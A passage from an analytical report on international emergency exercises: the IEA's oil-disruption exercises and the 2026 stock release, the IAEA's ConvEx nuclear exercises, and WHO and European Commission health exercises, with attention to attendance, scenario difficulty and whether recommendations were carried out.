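The IEA's general description of the programme gives only its starting year, 2002, but the American notices give many of the dates. *International Energy Agency Meetings* (2008) dates the fourth exercise to June 2008, and *International Energy Agency Meetings* (2010) dates the fifth to November 2010. UPI (2012) reported on the sixth. The seventh appears in both the Department of Energy's *International Energy Agency Meeting* (2014) and McAleavey's *IEA prepares for oil supply disruption scenarios* (2014). The remaining entries come from IEA announcements and later notices.

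| Exercise | Date | Published attendance |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 23–25 June 2008 | No figure found |
| Fifth | 16–18 November 2010 | No figure found |
| Sixth | Three days, reported on 30 November 2012 | Delegates included China, India, Indonesia and South Africa |
| Seventh | 17–18 November 2014 | Members and 10 non-member countries |
| Eighth | 29 September 2016, a session for committee delegates; main exercise apparently earlier | No figure found |
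| Ninth, probably the part in capitals | 5–9 February 2018 | 44 countries |
| Ninth, main exercise | 28–29 June 2018 | Members, Thailand, Morocco, Croatia, Latvia and Slovenia |
| None | 2020 | Postponed because of the pandemic |
| None | 2022 | None |
| Tenth | 19 November 2024 | More than 100 delegates from members and at least eight non-member countries |
| Next | 17–18 November 2026 (scheduled) | No report found |

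The two entries for 2018 are easy to confuse. The IEA's account for the OECD describes a single exercise that year, attended by all the members and by Chile, Mexico, China, India, Indonesia, Morocco, Thailand and the European Commission. That list matches the February event, whose date the UPI report of 12 February confirms. The IEA (2018) said afterwards that 44 countries took part: its 29 members, two joining countries, five partners with "association" status and eight EU countries outside the IEA. But when the IEA (2018) described the Paris meeting in June, it named only five non-members, which did not include China, India or Indonesia.

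The February event tested communications and data reporting, so it was most likely the email part of the ninth exercise. The March agenda of the members' emergency committee, reproduced in another of the Department of Energy's *International Energy Agency Meetings* (2018) notices, supports this because it treats the ninth exercise as one project with a part in national capitals and a main part. The agenda is not conclusive, since it still lists both parts under "planning" a month after the February event. In any case, the figure of 44 countries is for 2018, and using it as attendance at the Paris meeting would overestimate that attendance.

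The figure also makes the programme look slightly better than it is. The eight EU countries outside the IEA took part "via the European Commission", so it is unclear whether their own officials had anything to do. The IEA called this the broadest "real participation" ever and said that partner countries had only observed earlier exercises. In 2014, however, according to McAleavey, its executive director described members and partners as working together to find solutions, and counted that year's exercise as the fourth to include both. Part of the growth in attendance may therefore come from a change in who counts as a participant.

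#### Six years without an exercise

The IEA held nine exercises from 2002 to 2018, the number a two-yearly programme should produce. It then held none for six years and nearly five months. The numbering confirms this gap, because the June 2018 exercise was the ninth and the IEA called the November 2024 exercise the tenth. (The announcement of the tenth gives no year, but a copy the IEA (2024) distributed on 22 November does.) The announcement still described the exercises as biennial.

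The IEA says it postponed the 2020 exercise because of the COVID-19 pandemic. That was a good reason not to bring delegates from several continents to Paris, but a poor reason to stop the exercise in capitals, which takes place by email. The IAEA still held its assistance exercise in March 2020. The pandemic is also a weaker explanation for the later years of the delay. The emergency committee had planned a meeting for November 2022 that people could attend in person, according to the Department of Energy's *International Energy Agency Meetings* (2022), but the next exercise was still two years away.

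The 2022 crisis may better explain the later delay, since members released stocks twice that year and the officials who would have organised an exercise were presumably busy responding. Handling a real crisis teaches the officials involved more than a simulation would, but it does little for those who take up their posts afterwards. If staff turnover is the reason for holding exercises, as the IEA says, a six-year gap defeats much of their purpose. Some delegates must have faced the 2022 crisis without ever having attended an exercise.

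The IEA continued some of its training. It had held joint exercises with Thailand in 2009, India in 2012 and China in 2015, according to the IEA, and it sent experts to exercises run by the Asia-Pacific economic forum APEC in the Philippines, Australia and Chile, the last of them in 2019. These helped other countries prepare but could not show whether the IEA's members were still able to act together.

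### Who attends and who writes the scenario

No decision of the IEA's Governing Board requires members to take part in the exercises. According to the OECD compendium, all of them generally do, and the exercises are part of the agency's two-year programme of work and budget. Participants pay for their own travel and accommodation. This arrangement seems to have kept members coming, so the lack of a formal duty is not in itself a sign of decay.

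More than 100 delegates came to Paris in 2024. If every member attended, that is two or three people per country at most, and some of the places went to companies and international organisations. The number would be reasonable for a training course. But whether participation was token depends on who the delegates were and what their ministries did during the exercise, and the IEA publishes neither. The IEA also does not say how many countries returned complete data on time in the email test. This would be the most informative figure from the exercise, and the agency could publish the total without naming the countries that were late.

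The secretariat team that runs the emergency response system also writes the exercise scenarios, so its members decide how hard to test their own work. A design group of senior national delegates and industry representatives guides them, and the emergency committee agrees the broad objectives beforehand. None of these people is independent of the players, unlike the facilitator, whose job is to lead the discussion.

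This does not prove that the scenarios are easy. The IEA says they have ranged from large natural disasters to geopolitical conflicts, and in 2016 delegates faced a disruption of oil and gas together. The people who run a system also know its weak points best. But the public descriptions leave out how much supply was lost in each scenario, for how long, and whether members' stocks were ever too small to cover the loss, so an outsider cannot tell whether delegates have faced a crisis that their plans could not handle. Even when a scenario is severe, delegates discussing "possible courses of action" have few ways to fail.

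### An evaluation behind closed doors

Participants fill in a survey after each exercise. The secretariat reports the results to the emergency committee together with its own review, and the committee reaches its conclusions in confidential meetings. The organisers and the players' own committee therefore evaluate the exercises. A survey can show whether newcomers found the training clear, but it is much less useful for finding out whether they could now do the job, because people are poor judges of skills they have not had to use.

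The IEA does not appear to have published a list of recommendations from any of the ten exercises, so their closure rate is unknown. Its account indicates only that the organisers consider the conclusions when designing the next exercise. That is sensible, but a better exercise would not fix a fault such as a country's data arriving late because nobody was on duty. There is no public sign of a plan that assigns such repairs to a government with a deadline. The old tests left more evidence of follow-up, including the "Action Programme" that followed the last of them.

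Confidentiality is useful because traders could profit from knowing which governments are slow to release oil. The IEA could still publish the number of recommendations and the number completed.

Committee meetings were also closed in the 1980s, but the public could learn about the tests because GAO attended them and published what it saw. The American notices for 2018 still list GAO, under its former name, among the bodies that may send representatives to meetings connected with the exercise. However, GAO does not appear to have published an audit of any exercise in the present series.

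### A smaller task needs less rehearsal

The strongest defence of the short exercises is that the members have chosen a response that is easier to rehearse. In a collective action, each country supplies oil in proportion to its share of the members' total consumption, either by selling government oil or by lowering the stocks that companies must hold. The market then determines where the oil goes. Nobody at the IEA has to match tankers with ports or settle prices, so the exercises can leave out most of what occupied participants in the old tests.

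The IEA has other ways to examine what the exercises omit. Its members review one another's stockholding and emergency policies every five years. In November 2025, a few months before the IEA's largest-ever stock release, the emergency committee was due to consider a new survey of how fast members could draw down their public stocks, according to the Department of Energy's *International Energy Agency Meetings* (2025). Such a survey may check physical capacity better than delegates in a discussion group can.

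Wider attendance also counts in the programme's favour. The participants in February 2018 represented about 70 per cent of world oil demand, compared with 46 per cent for IEA members alone. A release of emergency stocks works less well if large importers outside the IEA use it to build up their own stocks, so it helps if their officials know the procedure.

These points justify ending the eight-week tests, but they do not justify a gap of six years or explain why the agency keeps even total results private. Exercises in the new series could reveal less than those in the old one, mostly because there was less to test. The gap after 2018 is a clearer case of decay, since the IEA failed to hold even the modest exercise it considered necessary.

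### The 2026 release as evidence

In March 2026 the members had to use what they had practised, after the US-Israeli war with Iran disrupted tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz. On 11 March, 11 days after the war began, all 32 agreed to make 400 million barrels of oil available (Hernandez and Lawler, 2026, *IEA members agree to record strategic oil reserve release to tame prices*). The release was more than twice the size of the previous record, set in 2022.

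Members also moved quickly on the next steps, submitting individual plans by 15 March, according to the IEA (2026). Countries in Asia and Oceania would make oil available immediately, and those in Europe and the Americas from the end of the month. The IEA (2026) then gave a fuller list of contributions from 30 countries, totalling 426 million barrels. About 28 million of these were extra production by Canada and Mexico, so stocks supplied roughly the 400 million that members had promised. Seven countries, contributing 47 million barrels in total, had not yet decided whether their share would come from public or company stocks, or how much of it would be crude oil.

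An official who had attended the exercise in November 2024, 16 months earlier, would have known what such a plan should contain and where to send it. It is quite possible that this saved time. But several other explanations fit the same facts:

- Many of the officials had probably worked on the two releases of 2022, which would have taught them more than a simulation.
- Ministers drove the decision. The energy ministers of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, discussed a release at the IEA's headquarters on 10 March, according to the IEA's *France 2026* (2026), and the members agreed on one the next day.
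- The disruption was the largest in the history of the oil market, so the case for acting needed little discussion. A smaller or more ambiguous shortage would have been a harder test of the members' ability to agree.

The earlier releases do not show how much the exercises contribute either, because members have agreed to release stocks both with and without recent training. They did so without it in 1991, before the series existed, and twice in 2022, when they had not held a main exercise for more than three and a half years. Their ability to agree in either case is reassuring about the system.

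The confidential evaluations could settle part of the question. Suppose the review of the 2024 exercise recorded that ten countries sent incomplete data, and that the secretariat then worked with each of them. If nine of the ten sent complete plans in March 2026, this would be good evidence that the exercise had exposed a fault and led members to fix it. If the review contained only praise for the news clips, the members' performance in 2026 would need another explanation. Without the review, the 2026 release shows that members could agree quickly in a severe crisis, but not why.

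Delivery went less smoothly than the decision. Seven months later the release was still unfinished, and on 7 October the members agreed to complete it as soon as possible and to prioritise diesel, which had become very scarce, according to *The IEA wants to empty its oil reserves faster* (Occhino, 2026). Some governments had completed their releases by then, and others may have planned from the start to spread their sales over many months, so the delay is not necessarily a failure. Still, the hard questions in October were how fast oil could leave storage and whether it was the right kind. The United States, which had promised 172 million barrels, was drawing on a reserve that a June GAO report described as ageing and without a target size. Delegates in Paris could have raised these questions, but they could not have measured pumping speeds through discussion.

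The members were due to discuss the release at a committee meeting in June 2026, in a session closed to non-members. The Department of Energy's *International Energy Agency Meetings* (2026) lists emergency data collection, which the email test is supposed to check, as the next item on the agenda. The department's *International Energy Agency Meetings* (2024) also lists the review of the 2022 releases, made in the previous crisis, for a closed session. That session was scheduled two years after the releases and eight months before the exercise that could have used the review.

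## The IAEA's nuclear emergency exercises

The IAEA has kept fairly close to its exercise timetable, whereas the IEA went more than six years without an exercise. The IAEA's Convention Exercises, or ConvEx, also test more than the IEA's modern exercises do, because some set time limits and activate emergency centres. Outsiders can study two of the largest, held in 2005 and 2013, in detail because the IAEA's evaluation reports are on its website, although they are marked "limited distribution".

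### From contact tests to full-scale exercises

The rules for each level appear in the IAEA's *Third Meeting of the Representatives of Competent Authorities* (2005). Competent authorities are the national bodies that governments designate to send and receive messages in a nuclear emergency.

In a ConvEx-1 contact test, the IAEA's emergency centre in Vienna sends a message to each country's competent authority and to its warning point, an office that should be staffed at all hours. Under the 2005 rules, the warning point had 30 minutes to reply. The authority had until its next working day to log on to a secure website and confirm that it could do so. The IAEA announced the month of each test but not the day or the hour.

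Each ConvEx-2 exercise rehearses one part of the system. In one version from 2005, the warning point also had to alert the competent authority, which had two hours to confirm that it had read the message. In another, officials had an hour to fill in the correct form each time a fictional accident changed. The IAEA has since revised the set of exercises, and ConvEx-2b now covers assistance, ConvEx-2c covers an accident that affects several countries, and ConvEx-2e covers the agency's own technical assessment.

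For a ConvEx-3, the full-scale exercise, a host country opens one of its national exercises to the rest of the world. The 2005 meeting recommended holding a ConvEx-3 every three to five years. The IAEA organises about five exercises a year across all levels, according to its *International Exercise Builds Resilience for Emergency Preparedness*.

The contact tests showed that by 2005 most contact points performed well, but a small group consistently had serious communication problems. The IAEA secretariat reasonably concluded that repeating the same tests at the same rate would do little to improve matters. It proposed to hold them less often and to raise unresolved problems with the countries' diplomatic missions.

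The secretariat also noticed that more authorities took part in exercises held during their normal working hours, so it proposed running some ConvEx-2 exercises region by region. This would raise attendance partly by making the exercises easier to respond to than a real accident, which can happen at any hour. The contact tests still came at an undisclosed day and hour, so the programme kept one measure of readiness outside office hours.

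The public cannot easily find out what share of warning points answer the IAEA's contact tests within 30 minutes. The emergency chapter of the IAEA's *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2021) gives the number of participants in several ConvEx-2 exercises but no response rate for contact tests. The same is true of *Incident and Emergency Preparedness and Response*, the matching chapter in the agency's annual report for 2021. The response rate would be better evidence of readiness than any count of participants, and the IAEA could publish it without naming the countries that failed.

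### Counting participants

The IAEA's *ConvEx-3 (2005) Exercise Report* (2005) and *ConvEx-3 (2013) Exercise Report* (2014) list every participating country. The total for 2008 comes from Martincic and Obrentz's *43-hour Global Drill* (2008). The total for 2017 is the number expected just before the exercise, as given in PreventionWeb's *IAEA and Hungary to conduct international exercise to test global response*. The figures for the last two exercises are in announcements by the IAEA (2021) and in the IAEA's *Global Nuclear Emergency Exercise Concludes, Testing International Response in Simulated Reactor Accident* (2025).

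| Date | Host and site | States | International organisations | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2005 | Romania, Cernavodă nuclear plant | 62 | 7, besides the IAEA | 38 hours |
| July 2008 | Mexico, Laguna Verde nuclear plant | 75 | 10 | 43 hours |
| November 2013 | Morocco, Tangier Med port and Marrakech | 58, besides the host | 9, besides the IAEA | 25 hours |
| June 2017 | Hungary, Paks nuclear plant | 82 | 11 | 36 hours |
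| October 2021 | United Arab Emirates, Barakah nuclear plant | 77 | 12 | 36 hours |
| June 2025 | Romania, Cernavodă nuclear plant | More than 75 | 10 | 36 hours |

Participation rose between 2005 and 2008 but has grown little since. About as many states took part in 2025 as in 2008, while the IAEA gained members, so the share of members taking part has fallen. Parties to the Early Notification Convention are probably a better basis for comparison, because they have accepted the duty that the exercise rehearses. The IAEA counted 127 parties in June 2021, and 77 states took part that October, equal to about 61 per cent of that number. The percentage is approximate because a few parties are international organisations and some participants may not be parties.

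These totals do not show how much each country did. In 2013 countries could take part at one of two levels. At level A, their contact points only had to confirm that they had received messages. At level B, countries also tested parts of their own emergency systems. Of the 58 countries the IAEA listed, 34 chose level A, including Germany, Russia and the United Kingdom. The other 24, or 41 per cent, chose level B.

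The total of 62 counts all participants equally, but their involvement differed greatly, even among neighbours of the accident country. In 2005 Hungary involved more than 1,000 people in preparing, running and evaluating the exercise, and Bulgaria had 947 staff taking part. Serbia and Montenegro had no emergency response plans and no adequate regulator, so it chose the minimal level of participation and took part through two scientific institutes.

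The October 2023 ConvEx-2c exercise shows the same problem. The headline figure is 62 countries and international organisations, but the IAEA mentions only 30 countries that activated their emergency centres. That is 48 per cent of the 62, and a somewhat larger share of the countries alone.

Official announcements can hide this difference. When the 2005 exercise ended, the IAEA (2005) announced that the emergency centres of member states and international organisations "were fully activated". The evaluation three months later was more mixed. Ukraine's centre operated fully for the first nine hours and partially after that. A joint environmental unit of two United Nations bodies never activated its response system. The UN registry had forwarded ten faxes to the system's leader, and nobody else in the unit received copies. The evaluators recorded this as a critical fault, the kind an exercise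 ought to find.

The IAEA's announcements for the three full-scale exercises since 2013 give totals but do not break them down by level. In its 2013 report, the IAEA "strongly encouraged" countries to take part at level B, but without that breakdown, outsiders cannot tell whether more of them did.

### A volunteer host

A full-scale exercise needs a government willing to simulate a disaster on its own territory while foreign officials watch, and few volunteer. The competent authorities acknowledged this difficulty at their IAEA meeting in 2005 and asked their coordinating group to encourage more offers to host.

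Two exercises later, the IAEA had more trouble finding a host. In July 2010 it invited members to host an exercise planned for 2012, and in February 2011 it wrote to South Korea and China to encourage them to volunteer. After the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, it postponed the exercise to 2013. In July 2011 Morocco offered to host it. In November the agency asked countries with nuclear power programmes to reconsider, but none had volunteered by the deadline in March 2012.

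As a result, the first full-scale exercise after Fukushima simulated a terrorist attack instead of a reactor accident. In the scenario, written by Morocco's planners, terrorists set off two "dirty bombs", conventional explosives that scatter radioactive material. It involved 44 deaths and more than 460 injuries, and for the first time in the series, nuclear safety officials had to work with the police and security services. But Slovenia's evaluators found it "definitely less useful" for their country than a large reactor accident would have been. No full-scale exercise simulated a reactor accident again until 2017, six years after Fukushima.

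The organisations that write the scenarios are usually close to those being tested. In 2005, 2008, 2017 and 2025, the host plant's operator and the national regulator developed the technical scenario, and international bodies coordinated the rest. The operator and regulator know the plant's weak points better than an outsider would, but they also have reason to avoid a scenario that would make the plant's management or the regulator look incompetent.

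Participants know the place and date months beforehand. For the 2025 exercise, the IAEA's *Strengthening Global Nuclear Emergency Preparedness* gave the plant, both days and a registration deadline of 8 March, more than three months before the exercise. An earlier version of the notice, in PreventionWeb's *Strengthening global nuclear emergency preparedness*, gave dates in May and a January deadline. Organisers could hardly coordinate more than 75 countries without announcing a date.

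Organisers can still test readiness in an announced exercise by keeping parts of it secret. In 2013 the IAEA did not disclose the starting hour, which let level B participants measure how quickly they could activate their centres. Turkey's organisers went further and gave no warning to the national coordinating authority, the foreign ministry or the Turkish embassy in Morocco.

The accidents in the published reactor scenarios are physically serious. The Cernavodă plant estimated that the accident in the 2005 exercise had a probability of less than 2 in 10 billion a year. The planners chose such an unlikely accident because they needed consequences outside the plant. It was still not severe enough to threaten Hungary, so the Hungarians held a separate rehearsal six days earlier with a much worse accident and less favourable weather.

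The exercises may also be easier because players have to follow a script closely. After the 2023 exercise, a Romanian regulator told the IAEA that the hardest part was keeping players to the agreed procedures, "with little room for improvisation". In 2005, by contrast, Hungarian evaluators had wanted a less prescriptive national scenario that gave controllers and players more freedom. Players need to learn the procedures, but an exercise that keeps everyone to them cannot show what happens when they do not fit the emergency.

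### A government that keeps quiet

The Soviet government did not announce the Chernobyl accident until after Swedish instruments had detected the fallout. States then wrote the Early Notification Convention. An obvious scenario for the exercises would therefore be one in which the country where the accident happens notifies others late or withholds data.

None of the published descriptions of full-scale exercises includes such a country, and the conditions for hosts make one unlikely. According to the IAEA's 2013 report, a host must guarantee that it intends to maintain communication and exchange information with the agency throughout. This requirement is understandable, because dozens of emergency centres might otherwise spend a day and a half with nothing to do, but it excludes the most politically difficult failure from the exercise before planning begins.

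The 2013 exercise came closest. Under its plan, the news media would report the first explosion after 20 minutes. After 40 minutes, another state would ask the IAEA for information, and the agency would ask Morocco's foreign ministry. Players could practise following up an unconfirmed report, but because Morocco, the host, had agreed to cooperate, they did not have to decide what to do if the ministry refused to answer.

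The 2005 exercise produced a late notification that nobody had planned. The imaginary accident began at 03:00 Universal Time. Romania submitted its first message to the IAEA at 04:49, after workers in the scenario had stopped the first release of radioactive material. The agency did not publish the message on its secure website until 06:31. Some countries had already heard from other sources. Ukraine, for example, learned of the accident from Bulgaria 70 minutes before the IAEA's notification arrived.

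Austria's evaluators objected that the first international notification took about two hours, which would be too long for effective short-term protective measures. Neighbouring countries would have had the least information during those opening hours. The system later became much faster, and by the first evening the agency was publishing messages within about 15 minutes of receiving them.

At their IAEA meeting two months later, the competent authorities considered a proposal for notification deadlines. They agreed that the subject needed more work but rejected the approach and asked for "a more realistic proposal in line with actual capabilities". Setting deadlines that countries can meet is reasonable, but deadlines based only on existing performance cannot show that it is too slow. Romania had graded its own exchange of information in the exercise as satisfactory.

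The IAEA could rehearse its response to a silent government without asking a real one to play the part. Control staff could invent a country, have monitoring stations in neighbouring states report unexplained radiation, and then leave the agency's questions to that country unanswered. A ConvEx-2 exercise would be large enough for this, since the agency's duties already include checking unconfirmed reports.

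### More demanding exercises

The full-scale exercises have been more regular than the difficulty of finding hosts would suggest. Counting a forerunner at the French plant of Gravelines in 2001, only one gap between them has exceeded five years, and it did so by four months. That was the gap before the 2013 exercise, which Fukushima delayed. Martincic and Obrentz wrote in 2008 that exercises would become more frequent, which did not happen. But in March 2020, in the first weeks of the pandemic, the IAEA was planning the next full-scale exercise for 2021, and it held the exercise in October 2021.

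The IAEA has also made the exercises harder. Until 2013 nobody had tested the procedures for international assistance in a full exercise with many countries. In 2021 a team of experts from France, South Korea, the United States and the IAEA measured radiation around the Barakah plant as part of the Emirati response. More than 110 laboratories around the world analysed the measurements. In the 2025 exercise, teams from seven countries monitored radiation from the air and on the ground. This kind of work can fail in ways a discussion cannot, for instance if equipment does not arrive or one team's data do not fit another's.

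The public communication part of the exercises also became harder. No real journalists took part in 2013, and the evaluators thought the exercise would have revealed more if they had. The 2021 exercise introduced a social media simulator, where participants had to respond as a crisis developed online. In 2025 the IAEA expanded the simulator and added cyberattacks and threats to the plant's physical security.

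The IAEA (2025) describes ConvEx-3 as a test "over several days", but the last three exercises each lasted 36 hours, less than those of 2005 and 2008. Length affects who is tested, and a short exercise may depend mostly on the best-prepared people. Hungary found in 2005 that its second and third shifts needed more experience, and Spain reported a similar weakness in its relief staff in 2013.

### What happened to the recommendations

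The 2005 report is more candid than the agency's press releases. It uses three grades, "excellent", "satisfactory" and "unsatisfactory", and includes six unsatisfactory results. Romania gave itself one of them, for its handling of public information, and the UN environmental unit gave itself four.

The grades are still limited evidence. Only eight of the 62 countries supplied them, and participants evaluated themselves, whereas federal evaluators grade exercises at American nuclear plants. In Hungary, one person led both the team that controlled the exercise and the team that evaluated it, and the country received "excellent" for every objective. One IAEA official was likewise both lead controller and lead evaluator of the international part. The grades may be accurate, but nobody independent checked whether "excellent" meant the same in one country as in another.

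The two reports also show some problems recurring. In 2005 the evaluators found that response staff still underestimated the importance of coordinated press releases. A footnote adds that a similar lesson had been identified in earlier exercises, "but obviously not learned". The IAEA's report on the 2013 exercise compares its conclusions with those of 2005 and 2008. It finds substantial progress in coordinating public information and some improvement in exchanging messages, but "not much improvement (if any)" in consultation about protective measures, particularly between neighbouring countries.

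That comparison is useful, but it does not show which recommendations countries had carried out. The 2005 report makes eight recommendations and the 2013 report makes 14. Most name the IAEA or the member states as responsible, and none has a deadline. The 2013 conclusions do not go through the earlier list item by item, so nobody can calculate a closure rate from them. Readers can follow some of the problems and recommendations from 2013 through later announcements.

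| Problem or recommendation in 2013 | Later public evidence |
|---|---|
| Assistance untested in a full exercise with many countries | One international team in 2021, teams from seven countries in 2025 |
| Neighbours should agree how to consult on protective measures | Bulgaria and Moldova coordinated measures in 2025 |
| Scenarios should include nuclear security more often | Cyber and physical threats in 2025 |
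| Media should have a more active role | Social media simulator in 2021, expanded in 2025 |
| The IAEA should explore exercises lasting several days | 36 hours in 2017, 2021 and 2025 |
| More states should register what help they could send | 34 registered by early 2019, 35 in March 2020 |
| Decision-makers should play their own roles | No figures found |
| More states should take part at level B | No figures found |

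The agency and the hosts acted on most of the recommendations about what an exercise should contain. There was less progress on recommendations that depended on many governments doing more. The clearest example is the register of available help, which had 34 member states according to PreventionWeb. The IAEA recorded only one new registration in the year to June 2021. The Assistance Convention had 122 parties by then, so fewer than a third had registered anything they might send.

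Progress on consultation between neighbours is harder to judge. Bulgaria and Moldova coordinated in 2025, which is a good sign, but this came 11 years after the recommendation, and the announcement does not describe how well it worked. Better evidence may exist from 2021, when the OECD's NEA was responsible for surveying what governments outside the accident country decided to do. Such a survey could show whether neighbours gave their populations conflicting instructions.

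The 2013 report appears to be the most recent full public evaluation of a ConvEx-3. The IAEA promised reports after the exercises of 2008, 2021 and 2025 but does not seem to have published them, and there is no public report on the 2017 exercise either. Official contacts may well have received the reports through the agency's secure website, where it also posts evaluations of smaller exercises. The 2025 report was meant to inform an international conference in Riyadh that December, so governments probably had a chance to discuss its findings. Outsiders have only the announcements, which describe each exercise's new features but not which parts of the response failed.

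## Health emergency exercises under the International Health Regulations

Governments can probably read the IAEA's evaluations even when the public cannot, but the WHO often has no report on the health exercises it helped to organise. From 2016 to 2019 it supported 117 exercises and received reports on 56.

### Compulsory self-reports and voluntary exercises

Countries must report on their own capacities each year, and almost all do. For 2025, 191 of the 197 parties submitted a self-assessment, according to *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO's Work in Health Emergencies* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), an account of the papers for the 2026 World Health Assembly, the WHO's annual meeting of governments. A self-assessment can show that a country has a laboratory and a plan for using it, but it is little evidence of whether a test result would reach the right office outside working hours.

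In 2015, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, a WHO review committee recommended that countries stop relying exclusively on self-evaluation and add peer review and voluntary external evaluation. The WHO secretariat responded by adding voluntary instruments, including exercises. Because these instruments are voluntary, countries have to describe their capacities but do not have to show that they work.

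The voluntary part still involves much self-evaluation. Under the WHO's 2018 guidance, everyone who takes part in an exercise rates how well each capacity performed, on a four-step scale from "performed without challenges" to "unable to be performed", and the health ministry reports the percentages. The WHO can provide outside evaluators if the country asks for them. An exercise needs to test only one of the 13 core capacities to be included, so a short discussion of risk communication can count as much as several days of work in an emergency centre.

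One argument for keeping exercises voluntary is that a ministry required to hold one and send the results to the WHO could easily choose a scenario it was sure to handle well, while one that volunteers has at least some interest in learning. The WHO also encourages countries to share their reports by pointing out that these can show donors where a country needs support. That incentive is much stronger for poor countries than for rich ones, which have little to gain from publishing their weaknesses.

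### 117 exercises and 56 reports

The fullest picture of the WHO's programme comes from *Simulation exercises and after action reviews* (2020) by Copper, Mayigane and colleagues, who all worked at WHO headquarters. They collected the reports countries had submitted on WHO-supported exercises between February 2016 and December 2019. The reports often did not name the core capacities, so two people independently judged which ones each exercise had tested, then settled their differences with a group of WHO experts.

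The 56 reports describe 36 tabletop exercises, ten functional exercises, ten full-scale exercises and two drills. Two of the reports cover two kinds of exercise each. Forty-six of the scenarios were epidemics or pandemics. Ten used an invented disease, nine used cholera and eight used Ebola. Only one exercise tested a country's capacity for radiation emergencies, while two tested capacity for chemical events and four for food safety.

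Neither pattern proves that countries were avoiding hard tests. Health ministries have good reason to rehearse epidemics, and the WHO takes part in the IAEA's large exercises, which partly make up for the shortage of radiation exercises. The WHO also advises inexperienced countries to begin with tabletops and work up to more demanding exercises. Copper and colleagues could not tell whether countries were following that advice or simply choosing the cheapest kind. They would have needed several reports from the same country over time to see whether its later exercises were harder than its first.

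The reports' most common recommendations on emergency management included holding regular training and exercises, writing an action plan and defining roles more clearly. These may all be sensible, but a ministry can carry out a recommendation to hold another exercise without fixing any of the problems the last one exposed.

#### What the missing reports mean

Some countries may have written a report and kept it or sent it to a partner organisation, so the 61 missing reports should not all be counted as hidden failures. Copper and colleagues suggest that countries are more likely to withhold reports on chemical or nuclear scenarios for security reasons. If so, the count of one radiation exercise is probably too low.

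Tabletops were the majority of the exercises with available reports, but they may not have been the majority of all 117. Their share of the total could be anywhere from 31 per cent, if none of the 61 unreported exercises was a tabletop, to 83 per cent, if all of them were. The sample also leaves out exercises that countries ran without WHO support, such as the United Kingdom's Exercise Cygnus in 2016.

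Because of the missing reports, WHO headquarters could not check what happened after more than half of the exercises the organisation had supported. A country office might have known, but nobody could have calculated a closure rate for the whole programme. A complete set of reports would not have been enough either. WHO's *Simulation Exercise & After-Action Review Analysis Shows Need to Increase Awareness* (2019) found clear recommendations in every report from an earlier batch, but could not establish how far countries had carried them out.

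Countries were somewhat better at reporting on real emergencies. The WHO received 42 reports from the 63 after action reviews it supported in the same period, or two-thirds, compared with 48 per cent for exercises. The WHO recommends holding a review within three months of the end of an event, while people still remember what they did, but many were held later. In the 23 cases where Copper and colleagues could work out the interval, the median was 125 days and the longest was 399.

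### The European Commission's 357 recommendations

The European Commission's health exercises are easier to study because no reports are missing. Between 2005 and 2018 the Commission organised 17 exercises, 12 discussion-based and five command-post. It also conducted two reviews during the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic. Researchers later read all 19 reports and extracted 357 recommendations. One person matched each recommendation to a core capacity, and a second checked the match. The researchers also recorded who was supposed to act on each recommendation.

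| Addressee | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| EU bodies | 211 | 59% |
| National governments | 64 | 18% |
| Both | 57 | 16% |
| Not specified | 25 | 7% |

The table makes responsibility look clearer than it was, because the researchers often had to infer the addressee from the rest of the report. An addressee such as "EU bodies" also does not assign the work to any particular official. Only six of the 19 reports named the organisation that should follow up each recommendation, and none contained or led to an action plan.

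This is partly because the teams the Commission hired to run the exercises and write the reports had no authority over the agencies and governments that would have to make the changes. They could recommend better information exchange but could not give a department a budget and a deadline for it. Some of their recommendations were also too general for anyone to tell when they had been carried out.

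The researchers searched for exercises up to 2021 and found none after 2018. This is weak evidence of decay, because 2019 was only one year and COVID-19 then occupied the people who would have taken part. The more serious finding is that reports from exercises held before the pandemic had already made recommendations similar to eight of the ten early lessons the Commission published in 2021. These included joint purchasing and stockpiling of medical supplies, and ways to counter false information about vaccines.

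This is good evidence that the exercises had found real problems, but the comparison cannot show that European officials had known what was wrong and done nothing. Ten broad lessons are fairly easy to match to items in a list of 357 recommendations. The comparison also starts from what went wrong in the pandemic, so problems that officials had already solved were unlikely to appear in it. If the EU and its members had carried out 300 of the recommendations, the remaining 57 could still have matched eight of the lessons. To estimate the closure rate, the researchers would have had to follow each recommendation forward from its exercise, and the reports did not contain enough information for that.

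### One recommendation from 2005 to 2018

The recommendation on sharing information in real time shows how hard it is to interpret a repeated finding. In 2005 an exercise called Common Ground led to a recommendation for an efficient online system where countries could enter data during a crisis and all the relevant bodies could consult it. Similar recommendations followed in 2009, 2013 and 2017, and again in 2018 in Taranis, an exercise on pandemic influenza. The first of the Commission's ten lessons from COVID-19 concerned weaknesses in international alert and surveillance systems.

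Neglect is the obvious explanation for the delay, and some evidence supports it. No action plan assigned the work, and EU institutions moved much faster once the pandemic made the subject urgent. Within about three years they created a health emergency authority, extended the mandate of the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control and adopted a new regulation on cross-border health threats. The speed of these reforms means that technical difficulty cannot fully explain the earlier delay.

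But the problem was also difficult, because a shared system only works if dozens of national authorities collect compatible data and enter it promptly, often from regional systems they do not control. The EU also changed many of its tools and procedures between 2005 and 2018, and the exercise reports alone do not show how much these changes achieved. Officials might have acted on the recommendation and made the system much better, yet received the same recommendation after an exercise in 2018 because users had come to expect more.

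The wording also became less specific. The 2005 recommendation described something that an official could build and test. By 2018 the recommendation was to strengthen information sharing and surveillance between EU agencies and their national and international partners, which is so broad that almost any later exercise could lead to the same recommendation, whatever had happened in the meantime. The five recommendations may not even have been for the same thing.

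All three explanations probably played some part, but the reports do not show how much each contributed. A more exact recommendation would have made it possible to tell. For example, the 2005 report could have recommended that a named Commission department hold a test by the end of 2006 in which 20 countries entered their case numbers within a day. Never holding the test would have been neglect. If the department had held it and only eight countries had managed the task, the next report could have described a hard problem and some progress towards solving it.

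The EU regulation adopted in 2022 fills part of this gap. It gives member states nine months to respond with an action plan when an assessment of their preparedness produces recommendations. It sets no matching deadline for EU bodies, although most of the recommendations from the Commission's exercises were addressed only to them. The Commission must hold exercises "as required", so it decides how often to hold them.

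### A telephone test with published results

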